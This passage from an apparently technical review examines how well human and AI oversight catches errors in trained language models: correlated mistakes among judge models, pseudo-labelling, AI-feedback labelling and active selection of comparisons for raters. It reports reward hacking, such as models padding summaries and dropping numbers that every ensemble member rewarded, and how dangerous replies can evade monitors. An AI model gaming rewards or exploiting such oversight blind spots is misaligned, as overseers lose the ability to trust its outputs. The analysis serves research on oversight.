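Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from the same base model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models of a given size did about equally well on ordinary test data. But when one of them was used to select the highest-scoring output from many candidates, reward models with a different pretraining seed scored that output much lower than those with the same seed. Separate pretraining therefore produced disagreements that could expose a bad selection.

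Using an ensemble of reward models also improved the choice of outputs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the output chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's output 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

The separately pretrained ensembles still shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against one of these ensembles, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Models trained to write factual summaries left out numbers, which made the summaries harder to fault. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that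 training can push outputs far from the reward models' decision boundaries, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Later theory supports the view that disagreement between models does not reveal errors they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a larger ensemble averages out independent errors but leaves any bias its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that an error common to all evaluators shifts their average score without adding to their disagreement.

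### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes, even though a committee of them looks much more diverse than an ensemble built from one base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to share their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

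Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure designed to correct for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors are independent, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

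On questions with two options, the chance agreement for these two models is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The tests were all multiple-choice, and Goel and colleagues did not establish the cause of this trend.

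The pattern persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, a second judge exposes about 40% of the first one's errors. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the three were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60, so a second judge would expose less than 30%.

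In Kohli's results, a larger committee of nine models from seven families provided only as much independent information as about 2.2 separate voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. A person reviewing disagreements would still have seen 22 of those 51, because the models chose different wrong labels, but would have missed the other 29, where all nine chose the same wrong label. A person who reviewed every disagreement would have seen about 90% of the majority's errors, but only by reviewing 68% of all items, an enrichment of about 1.3 over reviewing items at random.

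Some of these errors may come from faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that every model answered D to a science question whose listed answer is B. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because Kohli's nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent voters on items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label.

Other results are more favourable to disagreement. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how improbable that answer was under a second model. They scored this signal by the chance that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In the most striking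 pair of models, the signal scored 0.90, while the first model's uncertainty was no better than guessing, at 0.50. On trivia questions the advantage was less consistent, and for some pairs the first model's own scores worked better.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by the model's own measure, disagreement with other models was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Disagreement can therefore reveal confident errors that uncertainty sampling would skip. This is compatible with the evidence on correlated errors, because a second model can expose many of the first one's mistakes and still share the rest.

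*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) contradicts the idea that all models make similar errors. It found almost no correlation (0.12) between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although most of the other models tested had correlations of about 0.90 with each other. But in Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors of all 36 pairs, at 0.60. The two studies used different tasks and measured error differently, so both results may be right. If so, developers would need human labels to measure a pair's shared errors on their own task.

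### Which differences between models help, and at what cost?

The table compares less and more diverse groups of models. For win rates, higher is better. For error correlations, lower is better.

| What differs | Measure | Less diverse | More diverse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Win rate | 85.3% (single model) | 87.3% | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Pretraining seed | Win rate | 85.3% (single model) | 90% | Eisenstein and colleagues |
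| Model family | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues |
| Developer | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Developer, leading models only | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Level of capability | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company give the same wrong answer only two to seven percentage points more often than other pairs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that errors were not measurably more correlated within model families after controlling for capability and subject. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear family effect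 among 15 small models. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the lower correlation between families barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared two copies of a single small model stored at different numerical precisions. Disagreement between the copies added little to the model's own confidence for detecting errors. When one copy had very low precision, disagreement was misleading, because the copies disagreed most where the higher-precision copy was confident.

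The effect of different training data is harder to isolate. Changing the pretraining seed in Eisenstein and colleagues' study also changed which texts each model saw, but all the texts came from the same collection. Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the labelled data. This lowered the correlation between their errors by about 0.04 for one kind of probe and not at all for the other, and the rate of shared false acceptances did not change.

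A committee of people is more diverse than a committee of language models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry as much information as four to six independent votes. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But human labels are scarce, so adding more people to every case would defeat the purpose of using a committee of models.

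Pairing a leading model with a weaker, openly available one produces the largest fall in the table, but weaker models make many more mistakes of their own. Hossain and colleagues' leading judges were wrong on about 11% of comparisons and the weaker ones on about 34%. By the formula above, a leading judge from another company exposes about 52% of the first judge's errors and disagrees with it on 11% of comparisons. A weaker judge exposes about 57% but disagrees on 35%. If people can review 10% of the comparisons, chosen at random from the disagreements, they see about 45% of the first judge's errors with the leading partner and 16% with the weaker one. Choosing the same number at random from all comparisons would show them 10% of the errors, including some that both judges share.

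## What happens to cases that a machine labels for itself?

The selection rules described so far don't send a case to a person if the model is confident about it or every model in a committee agrees on it. Pseudo-labelling goes further and uses the model's answers to confident cases as training data for its next version. It complements uncertainty sampling, which sends people the doubtful cases. If the model is confidently wrong about a case, the next version trains on the mistake.

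### From Lee's pseudo-labels to FixMatch

In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network on labelled and unlabelled images together. The network gave each unlabelled image the label it currently rated most likely, with no minimum confidence, and recomputed these labels at every update. Because early guesses are poor, Lee gave the guessed labels no weight at first, then gradually increased it. With 100 human labels for handwritten digits, the method cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%.

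Lee argued that pseudo-labelling amounts to training the network to lower the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled cases. Entropy is also one of the scores that uncertainty sampling uses to choose cases for people to label. With 600 human labels, pseudo-labelling reduced the average entropy on new digits by 64% but the number of errors by only 41%.

The method relies on the assumption that cases with the same label form dense clusters, with few cases in between. If that holds, moving the boundary between labels into the gaps makes it more accurate. A dangerous reply that looks almost exactly like a harmless one breaks this assumption, because it sits inside the harmless cluster.

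FixMatch, by Sohn and colleagues, adds a threshold and makes two altered versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly shifted or flipped and one heavily distorted. Training then works as follows:

1. The network predicts label probabilities q for the slightly altered version.
2. If the highest probability reaches the threshold τ, the top label ŷ becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The network trains to predict ŷ from the distorted version.

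For m unlabelled images, the loss is

ℓ = (1/m) Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] × (−ln p(ŷ | distorted image)),

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the usual loss on human-labelled images.

Suppose a content filter trained in this way gives both versions of a dangerous reply a 96% chance of being safe. With τ at 0.95, the pseudo-label is "safe" and the loss is −ln 0.96, or about 0.04. Training nudges the filter's estimate towards 100%. If a person had labelled the reply "dangerous", the loss would have been −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, which is about 80 times as large, and training would have moved the estimate in the opposite direction.

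A higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. Sohn and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99 worked about as well as 0.95, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. The choice of which images people labelled mattered far more when there were very few of them. With one labelled image for each of ten classes, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when the images were highly typical of their class. When they were outliers, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

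### A pool with 100 dangerous cases

Very accurate pseudo-labels can still be wrong about most of the cases that matter. Suppose a pool contains 100,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous, and the model sorts them like this:

| Outcome | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label "safe", above the threshold | 80 | 95,000 |
| No pseudo-label, available for human review | 20 | 4,900 |

Of the 95,080 pseudo-labels, 99.9% are correct. The 80 wrong ones mark dangerous cases as safe, and they cover 80% of the dangerous cases. The model is trained on these wrong labels, and no person sees any of the 80 cases.

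The human queue has a higher share of dangerous cases than the whole pool, but it has none of the 80. If people review 1,000 of the queue's 4,920 cases at random, they will see about four dangerous ones, compared with about one in a random 1,000 from the whole pool. But the random review of the whole pool has a 55% chance of including at least one of the 80.

Even if people reviewed the entire queue, the training data would contain 20 dangerous cases labelled "dangerous" and 80 labelled "safe". Without pseudo-labelling, the model would have learned from the 20 alone. If the 80 resemble the 20, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones by four to one. If the 80 differ from the 20, the human labels provide little evidence against the wrong ones.

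### How retraining makes errors more confident

Researchers call it confirmation bias when a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured it on photographs of ten kinds of object in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their network stored its predicted probabilities for the unlabelled images and used them as labels in the next pass through the data. They found that, during training, confirmation bias made the network much more certain about the images it got wrong.

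With 4,000 human labels, this plain form of pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.40%. With 500 labels, the rate was 52.44%, worse than the roughly 44% for a network trained on the 500 labels alone in a slightly different set-up. The pseudo-labelling network learned from 100 images at a time, and on average only about one of them had a human label, so it learned mostly from its own labels. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse as human labels become scarcer, and that most of the damage may occur early in training.

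Arazo and colleagues reduced confirmation bias in two ways. They included at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100, and they used mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by blending pairs of images and their labels. With 500 labels, the two together cut the error rate from 52.44% to 13.68%, and further changes brought it below 10%. But repeating human labels more often can correct an error only if some of those labels are relevant to it. All the classes in these experiments were equally common, so the results don't show whether the methods work for rare classes.

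Unequal class sizes make the problem worse. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how training on single images changed a network's predictions for an image of a 4. With balanced classes, a wrong pseudo-label on another image gradually lowered the probability of the right answer. With unbalanced classes, the network drifted towards predicting the most common digit, whatever the image showed.

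Cheng and colleagues also gave the network a plain, single-colour image, which contains nothing to recognise. They proved that a simplified network's predictions for such an image settle at each class's share of the training data, and their experimental results on photographs were close to this. A filter with the same tendency, trained on data in which 99.9% of cases are safe, would give an input with no recognisable features a 99.9% chance of being safe, well above FixMatch's threshold. A new kind of harm could therefore get the pseudo-label "safe" because the filter has learned nothing about it.

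### Groups that start behind gain least

Pseudo-labelling usually raises average accuracy, but Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, showed that the gains are unequal. If a model is already accurate on a group, most of its pseudo-labels for that group are right, and training on them helps. If it starts with low accuracy, it trains on many wrong labels. To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues defined

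benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy without them) ÷ (accuracy if people labelled everything − accuracy without pseudo-labels).

For example, if pseudo-labels raise a group's accuracy from 60% to 75%, and full human labelling would have raised it to 80%, the benefit ratio is 75%. A negative ratio means that pseudo-labels made the model less accurate on that group.

The test used online comments that mention people of different races. The model classified each comment as toxic or not toxic. The table gives the benefit ratios.

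| Comments | 400 labels, unbalanced | 400 labels, balanced | 800 labels, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentioning Asian people | 25% | 29% | 13% |
| Toxic, mentioning Black people | 22% | 0% | 25% |
| Toxic, mentioning Latino people | 28% | 11% | 8% |
| Toxic, mentioning white people | −10% | 41% | 24% |
| Not toxic, mentioning Asian people | 27% | 15% | 4% |
| Not toxic, mentioning Black people | −8% | 14% | 11% |
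| Not toxic, mentioning Latino people | −14% | 7% | 17% |
| Not toxic, mentioning white people | 29% | −7% | 20% |

With unbalanced data, the model got worse on three of the eight groups. Balancing the groups in both the labelled and unlabelled data left one negative ratio, and doubling the number of human labels removed it. The figures for individual groups fluctuate, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one of them. Balancing also requires the developer to know which group each unlabelled comment belongs to.

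Zhu and colleagues' theory gives a rough idea of when pseudo-labels do harm. By comparing upper bounds on the error with and without them, they approximate a group's benefit ratio as

1 − η/Δ,

where η is the share of the group's training labels that are wrong and Δ is the gain that the extra data would bring if every label were right. For a group with 100 human labels and 10,000 cases in total, Δ is about 0.27 at 95% confidence. The ratio is then 81% if 5% of the labels are wrong, 25% if 20% are wrong, and −50% if 40% are wrong.

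This theory assumes that the model labels the pool only once. In practice it relabels the cases as it improves, which may explain why some groups with low starting accuracy gained in the experiments. But with only 150 human labels for ten classes of object, one method made the model worse on two classes, and another made it worse on four.

### Can different thresholds or rebalancing fix this?

One reply is to set a different threshold for each label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, count how many unlabelled cases the model confidently assigns to each label. In the basic version, the threshold for label c is

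τ(c) = τ × n(c) / (largest n over all labels),

where n(c) is that count. If the model rarely predicts a label with confidence, FlexMatch lowers the threshold for it, so more cases with that label enter training. With 400 human labels for 100 kinds of object, this reduced the error rate from FixMatch's 46.42% to 39.94%. On house numbers with 1,000 labels, the error rate rose from 1.96% to 6.72%.

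FlexMatch treats a low count as a sign that the model has not yet learned the class, which makes sense only if the classes are about equally common. FlexMatch also wouldn't help with the 80 errors in the example. The model assigned no case to "dangerous" with confidence, so the threshold for that label would fall to zero, and any case that the model rated more likely dangerous than safe would get the label "dangerous". But the threshold for "safe" would stay at 0.95. Since the threshold depends on the predicted label rather than the true one, the 80 would still enter training as safe.

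Rebalancing has a better record with rare classes. In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) trained FixMatch on images of ten kinds of object. The most common kind had 100 times as many images as the rarest, which made up about 0.4% of the total. FixMatch recognised only 22.2% of the unlabelled images of the rarest kind, or about 10 out of 45, and assigned most of the others to more common classes. In the example, a similar share of dangerous cases (20%) are not labelled "safe".

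Wei and colleagues also noticed that when FixMatch predicted a rare class, it was nearly always right. CReST therefore retrains the model several times, each time adding pseudo-labelled cases to the labelled set. It adds all the cases the model assigns to the rarest class but, at the usual setting, only about 22% of those it assigns to the most common one. An extended version, CReST+, also shifts the model's predictions towards rarer classes. CReST+ recognised 75.6% of the rarest class's unlabelled images, about 34 of the 45.

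The gain came with a loss of 3 to 7 percentage points on each of the four most common classes. A safety team might accept such a loss, even though 6 points on the 99,900 harmless cases in the example would mean about 6,000 more false alarms. The near-perfect accuracy of the rare-class predictions would not carry over to that example, because Wei and colleagues measured it on a test set with equally many images of each class. In a pool where one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the same error rates would mean that most cases marked "dangerous" were harmless.

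Both methods need a label for whatever they are meant to protect. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reports that methods for correcting bias towards common classes work less well when the unlabelled data contain classes that nobody has defined. The same problem arises within a class. Zhu and colleagues trained models on 20 broad categories of image and tested them on the 100 narrower kinds within those categories. Some of the narrower kinds had negative benefit ratios even though all were equally common. A developer can rebalance "dangerous" examples against "safe" ones, but cannot rebalance one form of danger against another that nobody has noticed.

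### AI feedback in place of human labels

In 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method extended machine labelling to the comparisons that train reward models, replacing human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements. The model read two responses to a prompt that might elicit something harmful and chose the better one according to a written principle. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. People still decided what counted as harmless by writing the principles, but they no longer compared individual responses for harmlessness.

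The judging model was overconfident here too. When it reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which weakens the effect of each wrong judgement but doesn't change which response the model prefers.

Later work made the labelling more automatic. In self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, a single model writes responses, judges them and trains on those judgements. Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 project, combined human work with the judgements of several strong language models. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches and warns that self-rewarding models can reinforce their own mistakes without outside checks.

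Using a separate model as the judge avoids some of this, since it won't make exactly the same errors as the model in training. But the two will probably still share many errors, and the leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' study were wrong on nearly three in ten comparisons from a safety dataset. A developer who replaced people with such judges would train on those wrong labels.

### How CoAct divides the comparisons

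CoAct combines self-labelled comparisons with ones labelled by an outside source, which Xu and colleagues call the oracle. For each problem, the model writes eight answers. The most common final answer becomes the preferred response and the least common the rejected one. CoAct then sorts the resulting comparisons:

- If the top answer appears in fewer than about half of the eight responses, the comparison is inconsistent. The 150 least consistent ones in each round go to the oracle, and the rest drop out.
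- Among the consistent comparisons, the 150 whose problems are least like any that the oracle has already confirmed also go to the oracle. CoAct measures likeness by distance between the model's internal representations of the problems.
- The other consistent comparisons keep the model's own label and go straight into training.

CoAct also has the model write new problems similar to those it has solved correctly. If the model's answers to a new problem are consistent enough, CoAct adds the problem to the training set with the model's own label. The training set therefore grows mainly where the model already does well.

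The distance check looks for confident errors, which agreement among eight answers can hide, by selecting self-labels on unfamiliar problems. In the fourth round, for one of the two models tested, the oracle found that 83% to 87% of the self-labels selected this way were wrong, depending on the dataset. When Xu and colleagues instead selected the least consistent comparisons from the same group, 70% to 74% were wrong. Random selection found far fewer errors.

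The check covers only 150 comparisons per round, so it can miss errors in the rest. Across all rounds and datasets, the oracle disagreed with 6% to 22% of the labels the model had assigned by consistency. A dangerous case, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, could also look familiar, and the distance check would then leave the machine to label it.

Self-labelling improved accuracy on primary-school mathematics problems. The weaker model started at 23.5%. After four rounds it reached 36.4% with oracle labels alone, 41.2% when Xu and colleagues added self-labels, and 43.6% when they also added the new problems. Choosing problems for the oracle at random gave 34.6%, and the best rival selection method gave 39.4%. CoAct's lead therefore came from the machine-labelled data, not from choosing better problems for the oracle.

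Xu and colleagues support this result with a theorem. If the oracle labels N comparisons correctly and the model labels M more with error rate ε, the mixture is worth as much as

N + M(1 − 2ε)²

correct labels. With 300 oracle labels and 700 self-labels of which 20% are wrong, that is 552. By this formula, self-labels help whenever fewer than half of them are wrong.

But the theorem assumes that errors are random. In the 100,000-case example, ε is about 0.0008, so by the formula the 95,080 pseudo-labels are almost as good as human ones. However, every dangerous case that got a pseudo-label was labeled wrong, and adding more such labels makes the model more wrong about dangerous cases.

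The results also provide little evidence about human oversight of harmful outputs. The oracle in these experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, and all the tasks were in mathematics and physics, where two responses agree if they reach the same number. There is no such simple test for whether a reply is harmful. GPT-5 did about as well without the answers, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that strong language models can substitute for people. If developers make that substitution, people may never see even the comparisons set aside for outside checking.

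### The case for machine labels

The case for machine labels is strongest when human labels are very scarce. FixMatch got good results from only a few dozen human labels, and a developer who didn't use unlabelled data would often get a less accurate model, with more mistakes for people to find. Self-labelling can also make confidence more useful. In CoAct, the correlation between consistency and accuracy rose on all three datasets over the four rounds, reaching at least 0.95. Arazo and colleagues saw the opposite with plain pseudo-labelling, so the outcome depends on how well the rest of the training limits errors.

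A machine can apply one written principle to every case without tiring, and a developer who finds a flaw in the principle can correct it and relabel everything overnight. Human labels vary from person to person and from day to day, but mistakes that point in different directions partly cancel out in training. A machine that misreads a principle will tend to make the same mistake in every similar case, so its consistency is an advantage only where its labels are mostly right.

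Machine labels can also spare people from reading large amounts of violent, abusive or otherwise disturbing material. The most disturbing material is usually easy to recognise, so a machine can label much of it "dangerous" without help, and a mistake there usually means that a harmless reply is blocked. The more serious errors are among the cases it labels "safe". People can check those for missed dangers and will rarely read anything upsetting. In the example, only about one in 1,200 of them is dangerous, so reviewers must read a great many harmless cases to find each error.

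## What do human raters see when language models are trained?

When developers train a language model on human comparisons, raters see only a small part of what the model can write. Developers decide which prompts to use, which responses to pair and who compares them. What raters see also depends on the model, because they can only compare responses it has written. Even 10,000 random comparisons, which show raters 20,000 responses, have only about an 18% chance of including a harmful reply that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

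A comparison also records less than the rater sees. If both replies are dangerous, the label records only which one the rater judged better. If the rater judges them equally good or bad, the label is the same as it would be for two equally excellent replies.

### Clips that predictors disagree about

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose comparisons for their game-playing agents and simulated robots. Raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. To choose the pairs, the algorithm took three steps:

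1. It sampled about ten times as many pairs as raters would see.
2. Three reward predictors each estimated which clip a person would prefer.
3. The pairs on which these predictions varied most went to the raters.

If the predictors give the first clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, the pair has a high priority. If all three give it 50%, or all three give it 99%, the variance is zero and the pair has a low priority, so shared errors tend to stay hidden, as in any committee of models.

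Christiano and colleagues compared choosing clips by disagreement with choosing them at random, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Their main experiments used human raters, but the labels in this test came from a simulated rater that preferred whichever clip had the higher true score. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks.

The timing of comparisons also mattered. In a separate test where all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true goal. Even in the normal design, the rate of comparisons fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. At that rate, the second half of training gets about as many comparisons as the quarter before it.

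*DERAIL* (2020) describes a gap in what raters see that no rule for choosing among an agent's clips can close. The clips show only what the agent currently does, and training pushes the agent towards whatever the predictor scores highly. If the predictor underrates an unexplored situation, the agent avoids it, raters never see it and the score stays wrong. Suggested remedies include slowing the agent's training and giving it a bonus for behaviour that is uncommon in the comparisons. An overseer may not mind if the agent avoids something dangerous, but the predictor's score for that behaviour is still a guess, which could matter if the agent later encounters the situation in use.

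More recent evidence from simulated control tasks also shows little benefit from carefully selecting which clips raters compare. *LEMUR* (2026) selected the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates and found a modest gain over random selection. The amount of behaviour in each comparison mattered much more than the choice of clips.

### A rule that prefers large gaps

Many language-model developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities imply a reward for response y to prompt x:

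r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a fixed copy of the model from before DPO, and β is a constant. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels out in comparisons. Online DPO uses comparisons between responses that the model writes as training proceeds.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a selection rule for online DPO. The rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates by averaging −ln π(y | x) over the model's responses. It then selects from these the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

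The first stage resembles uncertainty sampling, since it favours prompts that the model might answer in many ways. The second prioritises pairs with a large gap over close calls. If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, the gap is β ln 4. If training has left both probabilities unchanged, the gap is zero, so the pair has the lowest priority.

If a model almost always answers a prompt with the same dangerous cleaning tip, it would have low entropy on that prompt, so the first stage would probably drop the prompt. Random selection would sometimes show a rater two copies of the tip. The rater could then recognise the danger, but the comparison itself would give them no way to record it.

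Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions. AI judges of varying strength supplied all the labels. They included the weak reward model DeBERTa, a stronger one called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before DPO.

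Across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17, though many of the differences were small. It did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge:

| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
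| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round of selection and training instead of 9. A developer might accept the extra computing time to save hours of an expert's work, but here active selection saved no labels.

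Active selection had its clearest benefit for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. The model's accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed with active selection, but with random selection it fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to occasional training runs in which the model collapsed under random selection. The benefit wasn't reliable, however. When DeBERTa judged Llama-3.2-3B, active selection avoided a similar loss on harmlessness, but on instructions accuracy fell 9.4 points with active selection and rose 1.1 with random selection.

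One of the collapses shows what can happen when no person reads the outputs. Under the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's replies shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty. The win rate had still risen above 70%. A person reading any one of those replies would have noticed the problem, so even a tiny random review would have caught this collapse.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a modern model's own responses are already varied and informative. They tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so other rules or larger models might give different results.

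### Large gaps or close calls?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also found large gains from choosing pairs with large gaps. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a selection rule chose two of the 30 responses for comparison. Every prompt therefore gets one comparison, which leaves out 28 of its responses.

The rules use a reward estimate r for each response and a measure σ of how much an ensemble disagrees about it. One of the new rules, DeltaUCB, looks for the largest gap that the estimates leave plausible. It picks responses i and j to maximise

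(rᵢ + βσᵢ) − (rⱼ − βσⱼ),

where β now sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Another new rule, DRTS, draws a random score for each response from its range of plausible rewards and takes the highest. It takes the lowest from another such draw. An older rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome.

By contrast, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that near-ties are the most informative comparisons. Their method prioritizes pairs where the estimated gap between the two responses is small relative to its uncertainty. If the plausible range for a gap is wide but entirely positive, the winner is already clear, so the label can go to a pair with a narrower range that includes zero, where the winner is still in doubt.

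An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can change what raters see. Suppose four replies to a question about cleaning a bathroom have these estimated rewards:

- A gives sound advice: 2.0 ± 0.2.
- B recommends mixing bleach with ammonia: 1.8 ± 0.2.
- C rambles without answering: −1.0 ± 0.3.
- D gives sound advice in verse: 0.5 ± 1.5.

With β set to 1 and the ranges treated as standard deviations, the rules make these choices:

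| Rule | Pair for comparison | Chance that a rater sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any pair | 50% |
| DeltaUCB | A and C | 0% |
| DRTS | most often A and C | about 20% |
| InfoMax | B and D | 100% |
| Uncertainty relative to gap | A and B | 100% |

Whether a rater sees the dangerous reply depends on where it ranks. If the reward model scored B at 2.2, above all the others, DeltaUCB would pair it with C, and a rater would see it. Rules that favour large gaps can therefore show raters a dangerous reply that the reward model scores highest, which is also the reply that training would encourage most. They are more likely to miss a dangerous reply that ranks second.

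Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the chosen comparisons with DPO and scored it on four benchmarks. They separately trained a reward model on the same comparisons and tested how well it judged responses. The table shows gains over the starting model, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Rule | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
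| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones, and this held for several sets of prompts. But the highest fine-tuning score came from DeltaQwen, which produces training data without showing any of it to a human rater. It always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's is better.

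Pairs with a large gap in quality and near-ties serve different purposes. For fine-tuning, a strong response paired with a weak one gives a cleaner signal than two strong responses of similar quality. Zhao and Jun instead want a classifier that picks the right winner in every pair, and they report label savings on real preference datasets. Their guarantee covers every pair in the pool with high probability, including rare, dangerous pairs that a bound on average error can miss. But it assumes that preferences follow a linear function of known features. If that is wrong, for instance because no feature distinguishes ammonia from water, the guarantee no longer applies.

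The rule that Oh and colleagues tested also favours large gaps, but it gained little, most likely because the response pools differed. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different ability, so quality varied widely. In Oh and colleagues' study, both responses came from the same small model, and the implied reward measured how far training had shifted their probabilities.

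### A test with real human preferences

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared active and random selection for five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The tasks were simulated running, pen twirling and maze navigation. After eight initial comparisons, each method chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000.

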